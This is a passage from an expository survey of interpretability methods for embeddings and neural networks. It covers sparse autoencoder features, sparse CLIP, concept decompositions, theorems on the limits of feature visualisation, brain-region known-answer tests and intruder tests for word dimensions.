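Clavié and colleagues conclude that these encoders learn more than their usual scoring can use. The features in Latent Terms describe the token vectors, and the encoder may lose some of that information when it pools the vectors into an embedding. Someone using these features to interpret an embedding may therefore find information that the embedding doesn't retain.

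The features were also less abstract than one might expect. A language model classified about a third of them as responding to a particular word, such as "bridge", whatever the context. It classified only about a tenth as representing a narrow concept, such as buying and purchasing, and most of the rest as covering broad topics, such as archaeology.

### Building a readable embedding

A researcher explaining an embedding that is already in use has to account for that particular vector, and the reconstruction error measures how much the explanation omits. Someone who only wants to sort or search documents can instead build a new embedding with readable entries. The new embedding doesn't have to match an original, but it may work less well for sorting or searching than an ordinary one.

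*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds document embeddings from the internal activations of Llama 3.3 70B, a large language model. Llama processes a document, and an existing sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts its activations at each token into 65,536 features. The embedding lists each feature's highest value across the document's tokens. The features describe the document as Llama represents it, so the procedure works for text written by people or by other models.

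Comparing two collections with this embedding mostly means counting how many documents in each activate a feature. In one comparison, Grok-4 clarified ambiguities in prompts 20 percentage points more often than nine other models, as measured by a language model that checked the responses directly for this property. Having a language model read all the responses and propose differences cost two to eight times as much and found smaller differences.

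Jiang and colleagues also searched for features that occur together unexpectedly often. They used normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(i, j) = log[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / −log p(i, j)

Here p(i) is the share of documents with feature i, and p(i, j) is the share with both i and j. If two features each occur in 10 of 1,000 documents and always together, the value is log(0.01 / 0.0001) / −log 0.01 = 1. If the features are independent, the value is 0. To avoid obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", Jiang and colleagues kept only pairs whose names had dissimilar embeddings. They hid ten generated texts with odd combinations of features, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary texts. The method recovered the combinations, while a language model found them only when the documents were in certain orders.

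Readable entries also let a user ignore irrelevant properties. When Jiang and colleagues grouped solutions to school maths problems by an ordinary embedding, the groups reflected subject matter, such as money or travel time. When they kept only features whose names concerned step-by-step reasoning, the groups reflected how people had written the solutions, for example with "first" and "then". The new groups were not more clear-cut. A language model given only the group descriptions assigned 55 to 75 per cent of the solutions to the right group, compared with 42 to 98 per cent for the ordinary embedding.

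Jiang and colleagues point out that these embeddings take more computation than ordinary ones and were not optimised for measuring similarity.

### Training an encoder to be sparse

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) designed the encoder to produce readable embeddings directly. They widened CLIP's embedding from 768 entries to 55,296 and applied a ReLU at the end, so that no entry can be negative. They then trained the model with CLIP's usual objective, which brings the embeddings of matching images and captions together and pushes those of other pairs apart.

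A small example suggests why this produces sparse embeddings. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have no zero entries, but their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0. Without negative entries, the terms can't cancel, so two vectors have a dot product of zero only if they have no active (non-zero) entries in common. Pushing unrelated pairs apart therefore favours embeddings with few active entries. The ReLU also distinguishes the axes from other directions.

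In the main model, about 365 of the 55,296 entries were active on average. Qin and colleagues compared it with a dense model:

| Test | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images, average of six general data sets | 75.1% | 75.6% |
| Classifying images, average of six specialised data sets | 80.4% | 81.0% |
| Finding the image for a caption, first result | 45.5% | 43.7% |
| Finding the caption for an image, first result | 62.7% | 59.9% |

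Classification accuracy did not fall, but matching images with captions became less accurate. Qin and colleagues suggest that the sparse model concentrates on the main subject of a picture, while captions often mention several things. The wider output gives the image encoder 14 per cent more parameters, and they leave open whether the small gains in classification come from sparsity or the extra parameters.

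The features are easy to name because they respond to text as well as images. Qin and colleagues ran 98,619 words through the text encoder and labelled each feature with the words that activated it most. Most features, including those for dogs, cats and David Beckham, responded to related images and words. A label describes only the finished model, since the Beckham feature had responded to "goatee" and then "Ryan Gosling" earlier in training.

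They also connected the encoder to a language model that answers questions about images. For each of 50,000 photographs, they switched off the features most activated by the correct label and strengthened those most activated by another label chosen at random. The answers shifted from the correct label towards the new one, although strong changes to many features produced garbled output. This is fairly good evidence that the text labels match what the features contribute to an image's embedding, because the experimenters chose the features only by their response to words.

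### Choosing the names in advance

Another approach for image-text embeddings starts with the names. SpLiCE embeds a fixed vocabulary of words or short phrases with CLIP's text encoder, giving a vector cⱼ for each concept. For an image embedding e, it looks for a few weights wⱼ that minimise

‖e − Σ wⱼcⱼ‖² + λ Σ |wⱼ|

SpLiCE resembles an SAE whose dictionary is made of word vectors. CLIP places images and texts in different regions of the embedding space, so no combination of word vectors rebuilds an image embedding exactly. SpLiCE also solves for the combination separately for each image.

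GRACE, which Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) introduce in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, learns one procedure for all images or videos. It computes the cosine similarity between the image and every concept, and a small network reduces the influence of irrelevant ones. It then converts the results into positive weights that add up to 1, and rebuilds the embedding as

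ẽ = Q Σ wⱼcⱼ

The matrix Q moves the concept vectors towards the image region without changing their dot products with each other. Training requires each rebuilt embedding ẽ to be closer to its own original e than to other originals, but not to equal it. Training also preserves the similarities between images. If a dog photograph has a similarity of 0.8 with a wolf and 0.2 with a car, the rebuilt embeddings should have roughly the same similarities.

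Even so, both decompositions leave out much of what CLIP uses to classify images. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 61.9 per cent with the original CLIP embeddings to 48.0 per cent with GRACE and 42.9 per cent with SpLiCE. The rebuilt embeddings led to the same prediction as the originals for 60 per cent of images with GRACE and 51 per cent with SpLiCE.

GRACE did better at matching human judgements of whether two videos are similar in their actions, subjects, objects or location. Similarities computed from its weights had a correlation of 0.56 with human ratings, compared with 0.52 for a standard score from the original video encoder. Peirone and colleagues suggest that this is because the concepts filter out irrelevant detail. The improvement may also come partly from their training, which used labels such as "cooking" to give similar weights to videos of the same activity.

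Fixing the vocabulary gives every entry a name, but the name may not fit. GRACE often gave weight to "casio g", presumably after the Casio G-Shock watch, for digital clocks, cassette players and oscilloscopes. The entry apparently stood for digital displays in general. "Tokyo" was the strongest concept for rickshaws. A reader who took these words literally would misunderstand the embedding, although the weights could still help a program recognise the objects.

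### Useful features and correct names

If features work well in a task, that is evidence that they carry information, but not that people can interpret them. Shuffling the features' names would not change the results of a search engine like that of Clavié and colleagues, or Sparse CLIP's classification accuracy. An ordinary embedding also works well for search, even though nobody can interpret its entries.

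Tasks in which someone selects features by name are more informative. Jiang and colleagues let users describe a property in words, selected the features with matching names, and ranked documents by those features. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", the method found a text that repeated itself, while an ordinary embedding found a text about such loops. If the names had been badly wrong, the method would have selected the wrong features. After they renamed all the features using similar texts, the results improved on some collections, which suggests that the original names had been inaccurate or incomplete. However, such a search combines several features, so it can succeed even if some of the names are wrong.

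Park and colleagues tested the feature names with six graduate students in machine learning. In each of 600 trials, a student saw the names and strengths of a passage's features and had to pick the passage out of ten. The students were right 94 per cent of the time. However, the nine alternatives were random passages, mostly on unrelated subjects, so the names had to convey only the rough topic. The result is therefore weak evidence that a feature named "economic inflation" responds to inflation specifically rather than to any discussion of prices.

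In another 600 trials, the students saw a query and two passages, with their features, and predicted which passage SimLM would rank higher. They were right in 90 to 94 per cent of cases. They were still right 92 per cent of the time when SimLM had preferred a passage other than the official answer, so they were probably not just choosing the better answer. But they could have matched identical feature names in the query and the passages and compared the strengths, which would work even if the names were meaningless. Park and colleagues report no comparison group that saw the passages without the features, or with shuffled names.

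Researchers can also use features to find hypotheses, which they then test without the features. In the training data of the language model Tulu-3, Jiang and colleagues found that features for mathematics and lists in the prompts co-occurred with a feature for "hope" in the responses. They read the examples and saw that many responses to maths problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". They then wrote new prompts and found that Tulu-3 had learned to produce the sentence, especially for problems with several parts and a named character, and sometimes even for coding questions. The finding does not depend on the feature names being correct, because the final test used only prompts and responses.

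None of these studies measured how much such tools help people in their own work, and a very small trial would not settle the question. If five people tried a tool for exploring sparse features and all five interpreted a feature correctly, the true success rate could still be as low as 55 per cent. At that rate, all five would succeed about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

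## Proofs and known-answer tests of synthesised images

A synthesised image is an input that scores very highly on a unit or direction. Anyone who treats it as an explanation assumes that other inputs score high if they show the same thing and low if they don't. For example, if the image looks like a strawberry, photographs of strawberries should score high and photographs of trucks should score low. Researchers have tested this assumption mathematically, by working out when a function's maximum determines its other values, and by synthesising images for targets whose meaning they already knew.

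### How much a maximum reveals

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) treats a unit as a function f that takes an image with pixel values between 0 and 1 and returns an activation in the same range. A visualisation consists of the images with the lowest and highest activations, and their activations, f_min and f_max. This definition favours feature visualisation, because a real search may stop at a good image instead of the best one. The user can apply any rule to turn the visualisation into a prediction for every other image.

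One rule ignores the images and always predicts the midpoint between f_min and f_max. Its error can never exceed half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee anything better if the unit is a black box. For every rule and every unit f, there is another unit f′ with exactly the same visualisation and an image x for which

|f′(x) − prediction for x| ≥ (f_max − f_min) / 2

Two functions of a single number x between 0 and 1 show why. The first, f, rises from 0 at x = 0 to only 0.05 at x = 0.9, then climbs steeply to 1 at x = 1. The second, g, climbs steeply from 0 at x = 0 to 0.95 at x = 0.1, then rises gently to 1 at x = 1. Both have their minimum at x = 0 and their maximum at x = 1, so their visualisations are identical. At x = 0.5, f is about 0.03 and g is about 0.97. A user who predicts 0.5 is wrong by about 0.47 for both functions, and one who predicts 0.9 is close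 for g but wrong by about 0.87 for f. The visualisation doesn't show whether the activation at x = 0.5 is closer to the minimum or the maximum.

If x measures how closely a photograph resembles a perfect strawberry, the same picture of a strawberry is consistent with both f, which responds only to near-perfect strawberries, and g, which responds to anything slightly like one.

Knowing that the unit's function is monotonically increasing, piecewise linear, or computable by a small neural network doesn't change the guarantee, because f and g both have all three properties. Knowing that the network fits its training data as well as possible doesn't help either, because f is the best fit for one data set and g is the best fit for another.

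A limit on steepness can help. A function is *Lipschitz* with constant L if its value never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. If the user knows that L is 1 in this example, the function must be a straight line from 0 to 1, so every prediction is exact. If L is 2 or more, the midpoint again gives the best guarantee, because one function can stay at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climb to 1, while another can climb to 1 by x = 0.5 and stay there. Adversarial examples suggest that ordinary image networks are too steep for such a limit to help.

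Convex functions never rise above the straight line between any two of their points. Convexity rules out g, but Geirhos and colleagues prove that even then, every rule can be wrong by at least a quarter of the range, and the user can't reliably tell high activations from low ones.

Even affine functions, which are weighted sums of the pixels plus a constant, can be ambiguous. With one pixel, the minimum and maximum determine the line. With two pixels, consider

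0.9x₁ + 0.1(1 − x₂) and 0.1x₁ + 0.9(1 − x₂)

Both functions reach their maximum of 1 when the first pixel is bright and the second dark, and their minimum of 0 in the opposite case. When both pixels are bright, the first function gives 0.9 and the second 0.1. The visualisation shows whether brightening each pixel raises or lowers the output, but not by how much. Geirhos and colleagues note that a regulariser could distinguish the two functions. For instance, a penalty on large pixel values can make the optimal brightness of each pixel depend on its weight.

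Exemplars offer no guarantee either. Two functions can agree on their five highest-scoring photographs and still differ on others that are quite similar.

### What the worst case leaves open

The proofs show that almost every unit has a misleading counterpart, but not that training often produces one. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions, so a network could easily learn them. They leave open how often this happens, which depends on the training data and algorithm.

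The guarantee is also demanding because it concerns the largest error over all possible images, including noise. Someone could predict responses to photographs well even if no guarantee holds. Viewers also make assumptions, for example that a unit that responds to one strawberry will respond to a slightly different one. If real units mostly behave this way, these assumptions will help people predict activations, and in experiments people do predict them from synthesised images better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction with their theorems, which allow a particular viewer and unit to be well matched. They are concerned that viewers have no known way to tell in advance which units suit them.

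They also tested the theory's prediction that simpler functions should be easier to interpret. For 84 units of Inception-V1, they ran feature visualisation starting from highly activating photographs and measured how sharply the gradient turned between steps. Units whose gradients turned less at the start tended to be easier for people to interpret (correlation with the angle −0.36). How far the whole search departed from a straight line was unrelated to interpretability (correlation 0.02). They call this evidence preliminary.

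### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations show almost anything while barely changing how it responds to photographs. They then looked for a similar mismatch in an unmodified network, Inception-V1. They used its last layer, where each unit stands for a named class, so the correct interpretation is known. They reasoned that if a synthesised image for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

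They selected ten classes at random and synthesised ten images for each, using the 2017 method. In every layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations for a synthesised image and those for a photograph of the same class. Such a number means little alone, so they compared it with two baselines: the average similarity between photographs of the same class (s_same) and between photographs of different classes (s_diff). If s_vis is the similarity between synthesised images and photographs of their class, then

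normalised similarity = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

A value of 1 means that the synthesised image is as similar to photographs of its class as they are to each other, and 0 means that it is no more similar to them than photographs of another class are. For example, if s_same is 0.30, s_diff is 0.20 and s_vis is 0.21 (invented values), the result is 0.01 / 0.10 = 0.1.

The normalised similarity was close to 0 in roughly the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, a synthesised cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of pizzas or aeroplanes were. The similarity rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

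To check whether any unusual image would fail this test, Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the baselines with photographs from two other collections, one of which contains no classes from the network's training data. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections still resembled each other much more than synthesised images resembled photographs of their class. An ordinary change of data set therefore does not explain the result, but synthesised images may fail simply because they are far more unusual than any photograph.

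Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images, which goes somewhat beyond the evidence. A synthesised image that isolated the cause of a response would leave out the sofa and carpet that often accompany a cat, so it would be somewhat less similar to photographs. This could explain a moderate drop in similarity, but it less easily explains a drop to the level of an unrelated class in layers that are supposed to detect parts of objects. The experiment covered only one network and one method, and Geirhos and colleagues say that other networks might give different results.

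Other known-class tests also found problems with the 2017 method. Across five networks, the share of images assigned to the intended class ranged from 16 to 60 per cent, so the low accuracy that Görgün and colleagues measured on ResNet50 was not an isolated case. This can happen because an image that strongly activates the intended class may activate another class even more. On a t-SNE map of embeddings from the layer before the output, the synthesised images for five dog breeds collapsed to a single point, separate from the photographs, although the map can't show how far apart they were in the embedding space.

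### Passing the check

A method can do well on the layer-by-layer comparison by staying close to photographs. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise and maximises

d · f(x) − λ ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where h(x) is the vector of activations in a chosen inner layer. The second term keeps the altered image similar to the original as far as that layer is concerned. Conventional visualisations again had low similarity to photographs of their class. The altered photographs resembled photographs of the class even more than those photographs resembled each other. The result depended on λ. With no penalty, the images drifted away from natural activations, and with a strong one they matched photographs well in early layers but less well in later ones.

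Such an image can have high similarity and still be an incorrect explanation. In one example, the optimiser altered a photograph of an iguana to raise the network's output for "school bus", one of the classes that the photograph suppressed most. Features of a school bus appeared in the image, and a viewer could wrongly infer that the network had detected them in the original photograph. *Feature Accentuation* therefore adds a mask that hides changes in regions of the photograph that did not contribute to the target.

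Geirhos and colleagues give another example, in which every cow in the training data stands on grass, a unit responds only to grass, and its visualisation shows a realistic cow on grass. The image would pass the check, but a viewer would probably conclude that the unit detects cows. VITAL directly optimises this kind of similarity, so passing the check would be weak evidence that its images show what matters to the unit.

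### Directions without a known label

The theorems apply to directions in an embedding as well as to classifier units. A score d · f(x) is a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, but the encoder f is not affine, so the score is as complicated a function of the pixels as any other unit's activation. Its maximum therefore gives no stronger guarantee than the maximum of any other unit.

The layer-by-layer comparison is harder to apply to a direction from a sparse autoencoder, because the direction has no label, as a "cat" unit does, by which the researcher could choose reference photographs. The obvious substitute is to compare the direction's synthesised image with its exemplars.

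A mismatch between the synthesised image and the exemplars doesn't show which of them is misleading. If all the exemplars of a beak direction contain grass, a good image of a beak gets a lower similarity score because it lacks grass. The score can also be unreliable. If a direction responds to cats, foxes and cars, its exemplars may be barely more alike than random photographs. The denominator of the normalised similarity is then close to zero, and the result is mostly noise.

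It is also uncertain whether the numerical result would hold for an encoder trained without labels, such as DINO. Inception-V1 learned to separate named classes, and Geirhos and colleagues did not test an encoder trained without them. They recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis about it, which is how Jensen used his strawberry pictures.

### Brain regions as known answers

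Neuroscience offers known answers for targets that are closer to embedding directions than class units are. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) synthesised images for TRIBE v2, a model from Meta that predicts brain activity measured by fMRI. TRIBE v2 uses the internal activations of V-JEPA 2, a video encoder trained without labels, to predict the response at about 20,000 points on the surface of the brain. Nobody trained either network to have a "face unit", but decades of experiments have shown that the fusiform face area, a brain region, responds more to faces than to other objects.

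Bladon and Bent chose seven regions. For each, they searched for a still image that maximised

(mean predicted activation in the region) − (mean predicted activation elsewhere)

with a small penalty on the total strength of the image's waves. The second term is needed because the predictions for nearby regions are correlated, so an image that maximises the first term alone tends to activate many regions at once. They used greyscale images and the same settings for every region, and ran five searches for each from different random starts. They did not use a generative model, which could have supplied a face of its own.

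| Region | Known preference | Synthesised images |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | Small edges at particular angles | Dense fields of small edges and swirls |
| V2 | Contours and textures | Similar to V1, with slightly more junctions |
| V3 | Contours and textures | Similar patterns on a larger scale |
| V4 | Curves, parts of shapes, patches of colour | Curves two to three times as large as in V1 |
| MT (middle temporal area) | Motion | Radial or diagonal streaks |
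| Fusiform face area | Faces | Eye-like regions, noses, mouths and jaws |
| Parahippocampal place area | Scenes and buildings | Parallel straight lines |

The clearest successes are the face area, the motion area (MT) and the increase in scale from V1 to V4. The streaks for MT are striking because the images were still. Bladon and Bent suggest that V-JEPA 2 learned to detect signs of motion that are visible in still images, such as blur. The human motion area also responds to photographs that imply motion. Bladon and Bent did not optimise a video, so they could not tell whether the model's MT prefers real motion or only these signs of it.

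Neighbouring regions were harder to separate. The image for V2 activated V1 slightly more than V2 (0.158 compared with 0.138), and the image for V3 activated V4 more than V3 (0.251 compared with 0.179). For the place area, Bladon and Bent claim only that the lines are consistent across all five searches. Buildings contain many straight lines, but the images do not look like buildings.

The researchers judged the images themselves, knowing which region each one was made for. They also disclose that, in their main figure, they replaced one of the five face images with the clearest face the procedure had produced. In a stricter test, people who know the seven preferences but not which region each image was made for would match each image to a region. Random guesses would be right one time in seven.

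### Stronger than a real face

The best image for the face area had a predicted activation of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 for a photograph of a face. This is probably because the search found patterns that activate the model in ways no photograph does, as in the adversarial examples that motivate regularisation, and not because the image shows the region's ideal face. When Bladon and Bent allowed colour, the activation was almost the same (0.343), but fine coloured texture covered the face. They attribute part of the activation to this texture. The most strongly activating image was also not always the most face-like.

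The predicted activations of the face area for other images give a further reason for caution:

| Image | Predicted activation of the face area |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Image optimised for V3 | 0.123 |
| Image optimised for V4 | 0.144 |
| Image optimised for MT | 0.152 |
| Image optimised for the face area | 0.339 |

The streaks synthesised for the motion area activated the predicted face area almost twice as much as the real face did. Someone who had seen only the face-like images would have expected the real face to activate it more. The theorems allow for this error because the input that activates the area most can look like a face even if its responses to other inputs don't follow how much they look like faces.

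The comparison uses only one photograph and one drawing, so it may be unrepresentative. TRIBE v2 was trained on video clips, so a still photograph repeated for 64 frames may activate it less than a moving face would. Testing many photographs and clips of faces, houses and other objects would show whether the predicted region responds more strongly to faces than to other natural inputs.

A further uncertainty is how well TRIBE v2 represents the brain. *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (Nasirzadeh Orang and While, 2026) compared the model's predictions with an earlier study in which people in a scanner looked at two kinds of chart. The model correctly predicted which kind produced the stronger response for 11 of 14 reported effects on the surface of the brain, compared with an average of 7 from guessing. The agreement was mostly in visual regions, and some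 of the predicted differences were close to zero. The model also received the charts without the questions that the participants had to answer.

This makes failures in the known-answer test hard to interpret. The straight lines for the place area could mean that feature visualisation missed what TRIBE v2 had learned, or that it correctly showed that TRIBE v2 had learned to respond to lines instead of scenes. Measuring the model's predictions for photographs of landscapes without straight lines would help distinguish these explanations.

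## Intruder tests for word dimensions and sparse features

Known-answer tests can only be used on directions whose meaning researchers already know, which excludes most directions in an embedding. The *intruder test* doesn't have this requirement. A judge sees the items that score highest on a dimension, mixed with one item that does not belong, and tries to find the odd one out. This is easy if the top items share something recognisable, and otherwise the judge has to guess, so the test measures legibility. Unlike scores that compare dimensions with labelled word categories, it doesn't require anyone to list the possible meanings in advance.

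### From topic models to word embeddings

Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) devised the test in *Reading Tea Leaves* for topic models, which describe a document as a mixture of topics and a topic as a list of words with probabilities. Users of these models typically assumed that the topics were meaningful. Chang and colleagues found that models that were better at predicting new text could have less meaningful topics, so measuring predictive accuracy could not replace asking people. According to Mayhew's (2013) slides, also titled *Reading Tea Leaves*, each item contained a topic's five most probable words and one word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another, so a random guess had a one in six chance of being right.

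In 2012 Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell applied the test to word embeddings. *From Communities to Interpretable Network and Word Embedding* (Prouteau, Dugué and Guillot, 2024) describes the 2012 method, which factorises a table of how often words occur together. Each word's vector has 1,000 entries, most of them zero and none negative.

The usual intruder test for word embeddings uses the four highest-ranked words on a dimension and one intruder. The intruder must rank in the bottom half on this dimension and in the top 10 per cent on another. Suppose the top four words are "violin", "flute", "guitar" and "piano". "Glacier" could be the intruder if it ranks low enough on this dimension and high enough on one about mountains. Requiring a high rank on another dimension keeps out very rare or specialised words, which might stand out for that reason alone.

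The judges see the words in random order: flute, glacier, piano, violin, guitar. If two of three judges pick "glacier" and the third picks "flute", a majority vote counts the item as correct, while averaging over judges gives it two thirds of a point. Random guessing scores 20 per cent on average under either rule.

*Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) used the test to compare ordinary word vectors with sparse ones. Like an SAE, its method learns a dictionary of directions and a sparse code for each word, but it has no encoder network. It turned each 300-dimensional GloVe vector into one with 3,000 dimensions, about 91 per cent of them zero.

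For each of four embeddings, the test used the 25 dimensions along which the words vary most. This gave 100 items for the original vectors and 100 for the sparse ones. Three annotators found the intruder in an average of 57 per cent of the original items and 71 per cent of the sparse ones.

### SPINE

Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, trained an early sparse autoencoder on GloVe and word2vec embeddings. It converts 300 numbers per word into 1,000, using a ReLU capped at 1. Besides the reconstruction error, the training loss contains two penalties. If z_h is the value of entry h for a word and ρ_h is the average of that entry over all words, the penalties are

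Σ max(0, ρ_h − 0.15)²

and, averaged over words,

Σ z_h (1 − z_h)

with both sums over the entries h. The first penalty applies when an entry's average exceeds 0.15, but it does not guarantee sparsity. If an entry has the value 0.15 for each of 20 words, the first penalty is zero even though the entry is active for every word. The second penalty is then 0.15 × 0.85 ≈ 0.13 per word. If the entry is instead 1 for three words and 0 for the other 17, its average is still 0.15 and both penalties are zero. At a similar reconstruction error, the second penalty made the vectors 22 per cent sparser for GloVe and 67 per cent sparser for word2vec.

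To test the result, Subramanian and colleagues drew 300 of the 1,000 dimensions at random and wrote one item for each. Three crowd workers answered every item, and the majority decided. They tested the original vectors and Faruqui and colleagues' sparse vectors in the same way:

| Vectors | Made from GloVe | Made from word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.0% | 26.1% |
| Faruqui and colleagues | 28.2% | 41.8% |
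| SPINE | 68.4% | 74.8% |

Someone who guesses on 300 items will usually score between about 15.5 and 24.5 per cent. The original GloVe dimensions fall within this range and the word2vec dimensions are barely above it, as one would expect if the coordinates are mostly arbitrary.

It is less clear how much better SPINE is than the earlier method, whose vectors scored 71 per cent in its original test. That test used the dimensions with the largest variance, a different mix of embeddings and, for GloVe, vectors three times as long. Tuning may also have favoured SPINE, because Subramanian and colleagues chose its settings using an automatic coherence measure that correlates with human judgements, whereas the settings recommended for the earlier method came from a word-similarity task.

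SPINE's score also fell in a later test. Prouteau and colleagues trained SPINE on French news with a vocabulary of 323,000 words, compared with about 15,000 in the original study. They showed 19 master's students three top words and an intruder, and let them answer that they were hesitating between two words or that all the words seemed to belong together. The students picked the intruder without hesitation in 36 per cent of tasks, and in another 20 per cent they hesitated between the intruder and another word. Prouteau and colleagues give the larger vocabulary as a reason for the low score, but the language, the answer options and the removal of most names may also have mattered.

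### Independent components

SPINE changes the embedding by adding dimensions and making it sparse. In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, Musil and Mareček (2022) kept the number of dimensions the same and looked for better axes. They used independent component analysis (ICA), which first rescales the embeddings so that every direction has the same variance, then rotates them to axes along which the distribution of values is as far as possible from a bell curve. A mixture of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve, so an axis that departs strongly from one is less likely to be a mixture.

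Independent component analysis (ICA) of 512-dimensional word2vec vectors produced one component that was high for words about sound, such as "rumble" and "roar", and another that was high for words about animals. A third was high for the surnames of famous people called David, presumably because the embeddings were trained largely on news text.

ICA components have no natural sign, so Musil and Mareček tested both ends of each one, which gave 1,024 items. Three people judged the items. Musil and Mareček then gave GPT-3.5 a similar test, with words drawn from the top 20 instead of the top four. Because GPT-3.5's answers were biased towards certain positions in the list, they repeated each item five times with the words rotated and required three correct answers. They also ran a more limited test with GPT-4.

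| Judge | Original word2vec | Independent components |
|---|---|---|
| Three people, average | 31% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 28% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 51% |

Most components seemed to have a meaning at only one end, which may help explain why these scores are lower than SPINE's. If human judges found every intruder for half of the ends and guessed on the rest, with a one-in-five chance of being right, their expected score would be 50 + 0.2 × 50 = 60 per cent.

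Judges can agree on a pattern that a dimension does not follow, so their agreement alone does not show that the dimension is coherent. On the original word2vec dimensions, all three judges chose the same wrong word in 120 cases and the true intruder in only 90. On the independent components, the figures were 82 and 190.

GPT-3.5 and the annotators both preferred the independent components, but Musil and Mareček compared their total scores, which could match even if the two succeeded on different components.

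### A distance ratio instead of a judge

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, replaced the judge with a calculation that they took from a 2016 paper by Sun and colleagues. For each axis a, they selected the top five words and an intruder, then compared two average distances:

distance ratio = (1/d) Σ InterDist(a) / IntraDist(a)

The sum runs over all d axes. IntraDist(a) is the average distance between the embeddings of pairs of top words, and InterDist(a) is the average distance from the top words to the intruder. If three top words are at distances 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 from each other, IntraDist is 1.2. If the intruder is 1.7, 1.8 and 1.9 away from them, InterDist is 1.8, and the ratio is 1.8 / 1.2 = 1.5. A ratio of 1 means the intruder is, on average, no farther from the top words than they are from each other.

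On 300-dimensional word vectors, the ratio was 1.57 for independent components, 1.13 for PCA axes, and 1.04 for axes that were rescaled without a new rotation. All three versions are rotations of the same rescaled embeddings, so the distance between any two words is the same in each. The ratios differ only because different words rank highest on each version's axes.

The ratio does not measure whether people see a connection between the words. If an encoder places unrelated words close together, they score as a coherent group. Extreme values also raise the ratio. Suppose the top words all have the value 10 on an axis, the intruder has 0, and any two of the six words are 20 apart along the remaining axes combined. The distance to the intruder is then √(20² + 10²) ≈ 22.4, and the ratio is 1.12, even though the top words have nothing else in common. ICA selects axes with unusual distributions,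 which often have such extreme values, so this effect may explain part of its lead.

The ratio and the language model also ranked PCA differently. GPT-3.5 found slightly fewer intruders on PCA axes than on the original word2vec axes, whereas the ratio was higher for PCA than for the unrotated axes. The two studies used different embeddings, so this is only weak evidence that the ratio and a judge can disagree.

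### Sparse features without written explanations

The usual test of an SAE feature's written description can fail because the feature is incoherent or because the description is bad. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, returned to the intruder test to avoid this ambiguity. They also question whether an understandable feature must have a meaning that can be described briefly. In their view, it is enough that a person can tell intuitively which texts activate the feature.

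The SAEs were trained on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. Each item contains five snippets of 32 tokens, four that activate the feature and one intruder that doesn't. The active tokens are marked, and a similar number of randomly chosen tokens are marked in the intruder so that the marks alone don't reveal it. The four active snippets all come from the same tenth, or *decile*, of the feature's range of activations. A feature's score is its average over the deciles, so weak activations count as much as strong ones.

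The two authors judged 56 features and were right 65 per cent of the time, or 78 per cent for the strongest activations. A third scored above 80 per cent, and one in seven scored below 30. They knew the purpose of the study and saw the same feature more than once, so they could learn from earlier items, although they mixed the features to reduce this effect. Most features had only 10 to 20 human trials. With 10 trials, a feature whose true score is 65 per cent will often score anywhere between 50 and 80.

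Paulo and Belrose then gave the test to language models, which saw each item afresh, and compared the scores feature by feature:

| Judge | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.84 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.83 |
| QwQ 32b | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70b | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8b | 0.64 |

The rank correlation between Claude's scores and the human scores was 0.85. On a smaller set of 40 features, the two people's scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. These last figures are rough, because each feature had only three to five trials. A capable model seems able to rank features about as a person would, but its absolute scores are less reliable. People mostly did better than Claude, and Llama 3.1 8b was right only 27 per cent of the time, so a weak judge can make good features look incoherent.

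As a cheaper alternative, Paulo and Belrose tried a text encoder with 22 million parameters. It embeds some snippets that activate the feature, some that don't, and one further snippet of each kind, called a query. For the active query q₊,

Δ₊ = (average cosine similarity of q₊ with the active snippets) − (average with the inactive ones)

If these averages are 0.45 and 0.15, Δ₊ is 0.30, which means the query is closer to its own group. Δ₋ is calculated the same way for the inactive query, with the two groups swapped. Over many queries, these values give a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

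This score correlated at only 0.48 with the human results. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the encoder responds to the snippet as a whole and largely ignores the marked tokens. This may matter less for features of document embeddings, which describe an entire text, but the study did not test any.

### What a high score can hide

An intruder test on a word dimension uses only four of the words that activate it. In SPINE, a dimension can average 0.15 over 15,000 words, so with values close to 0 or 1 it can be active for around 2,250 of them. If a dimension responds to musical instruments and slightly less strongly to rivers, its top four words may all be instruments, in which case it will pass the test.

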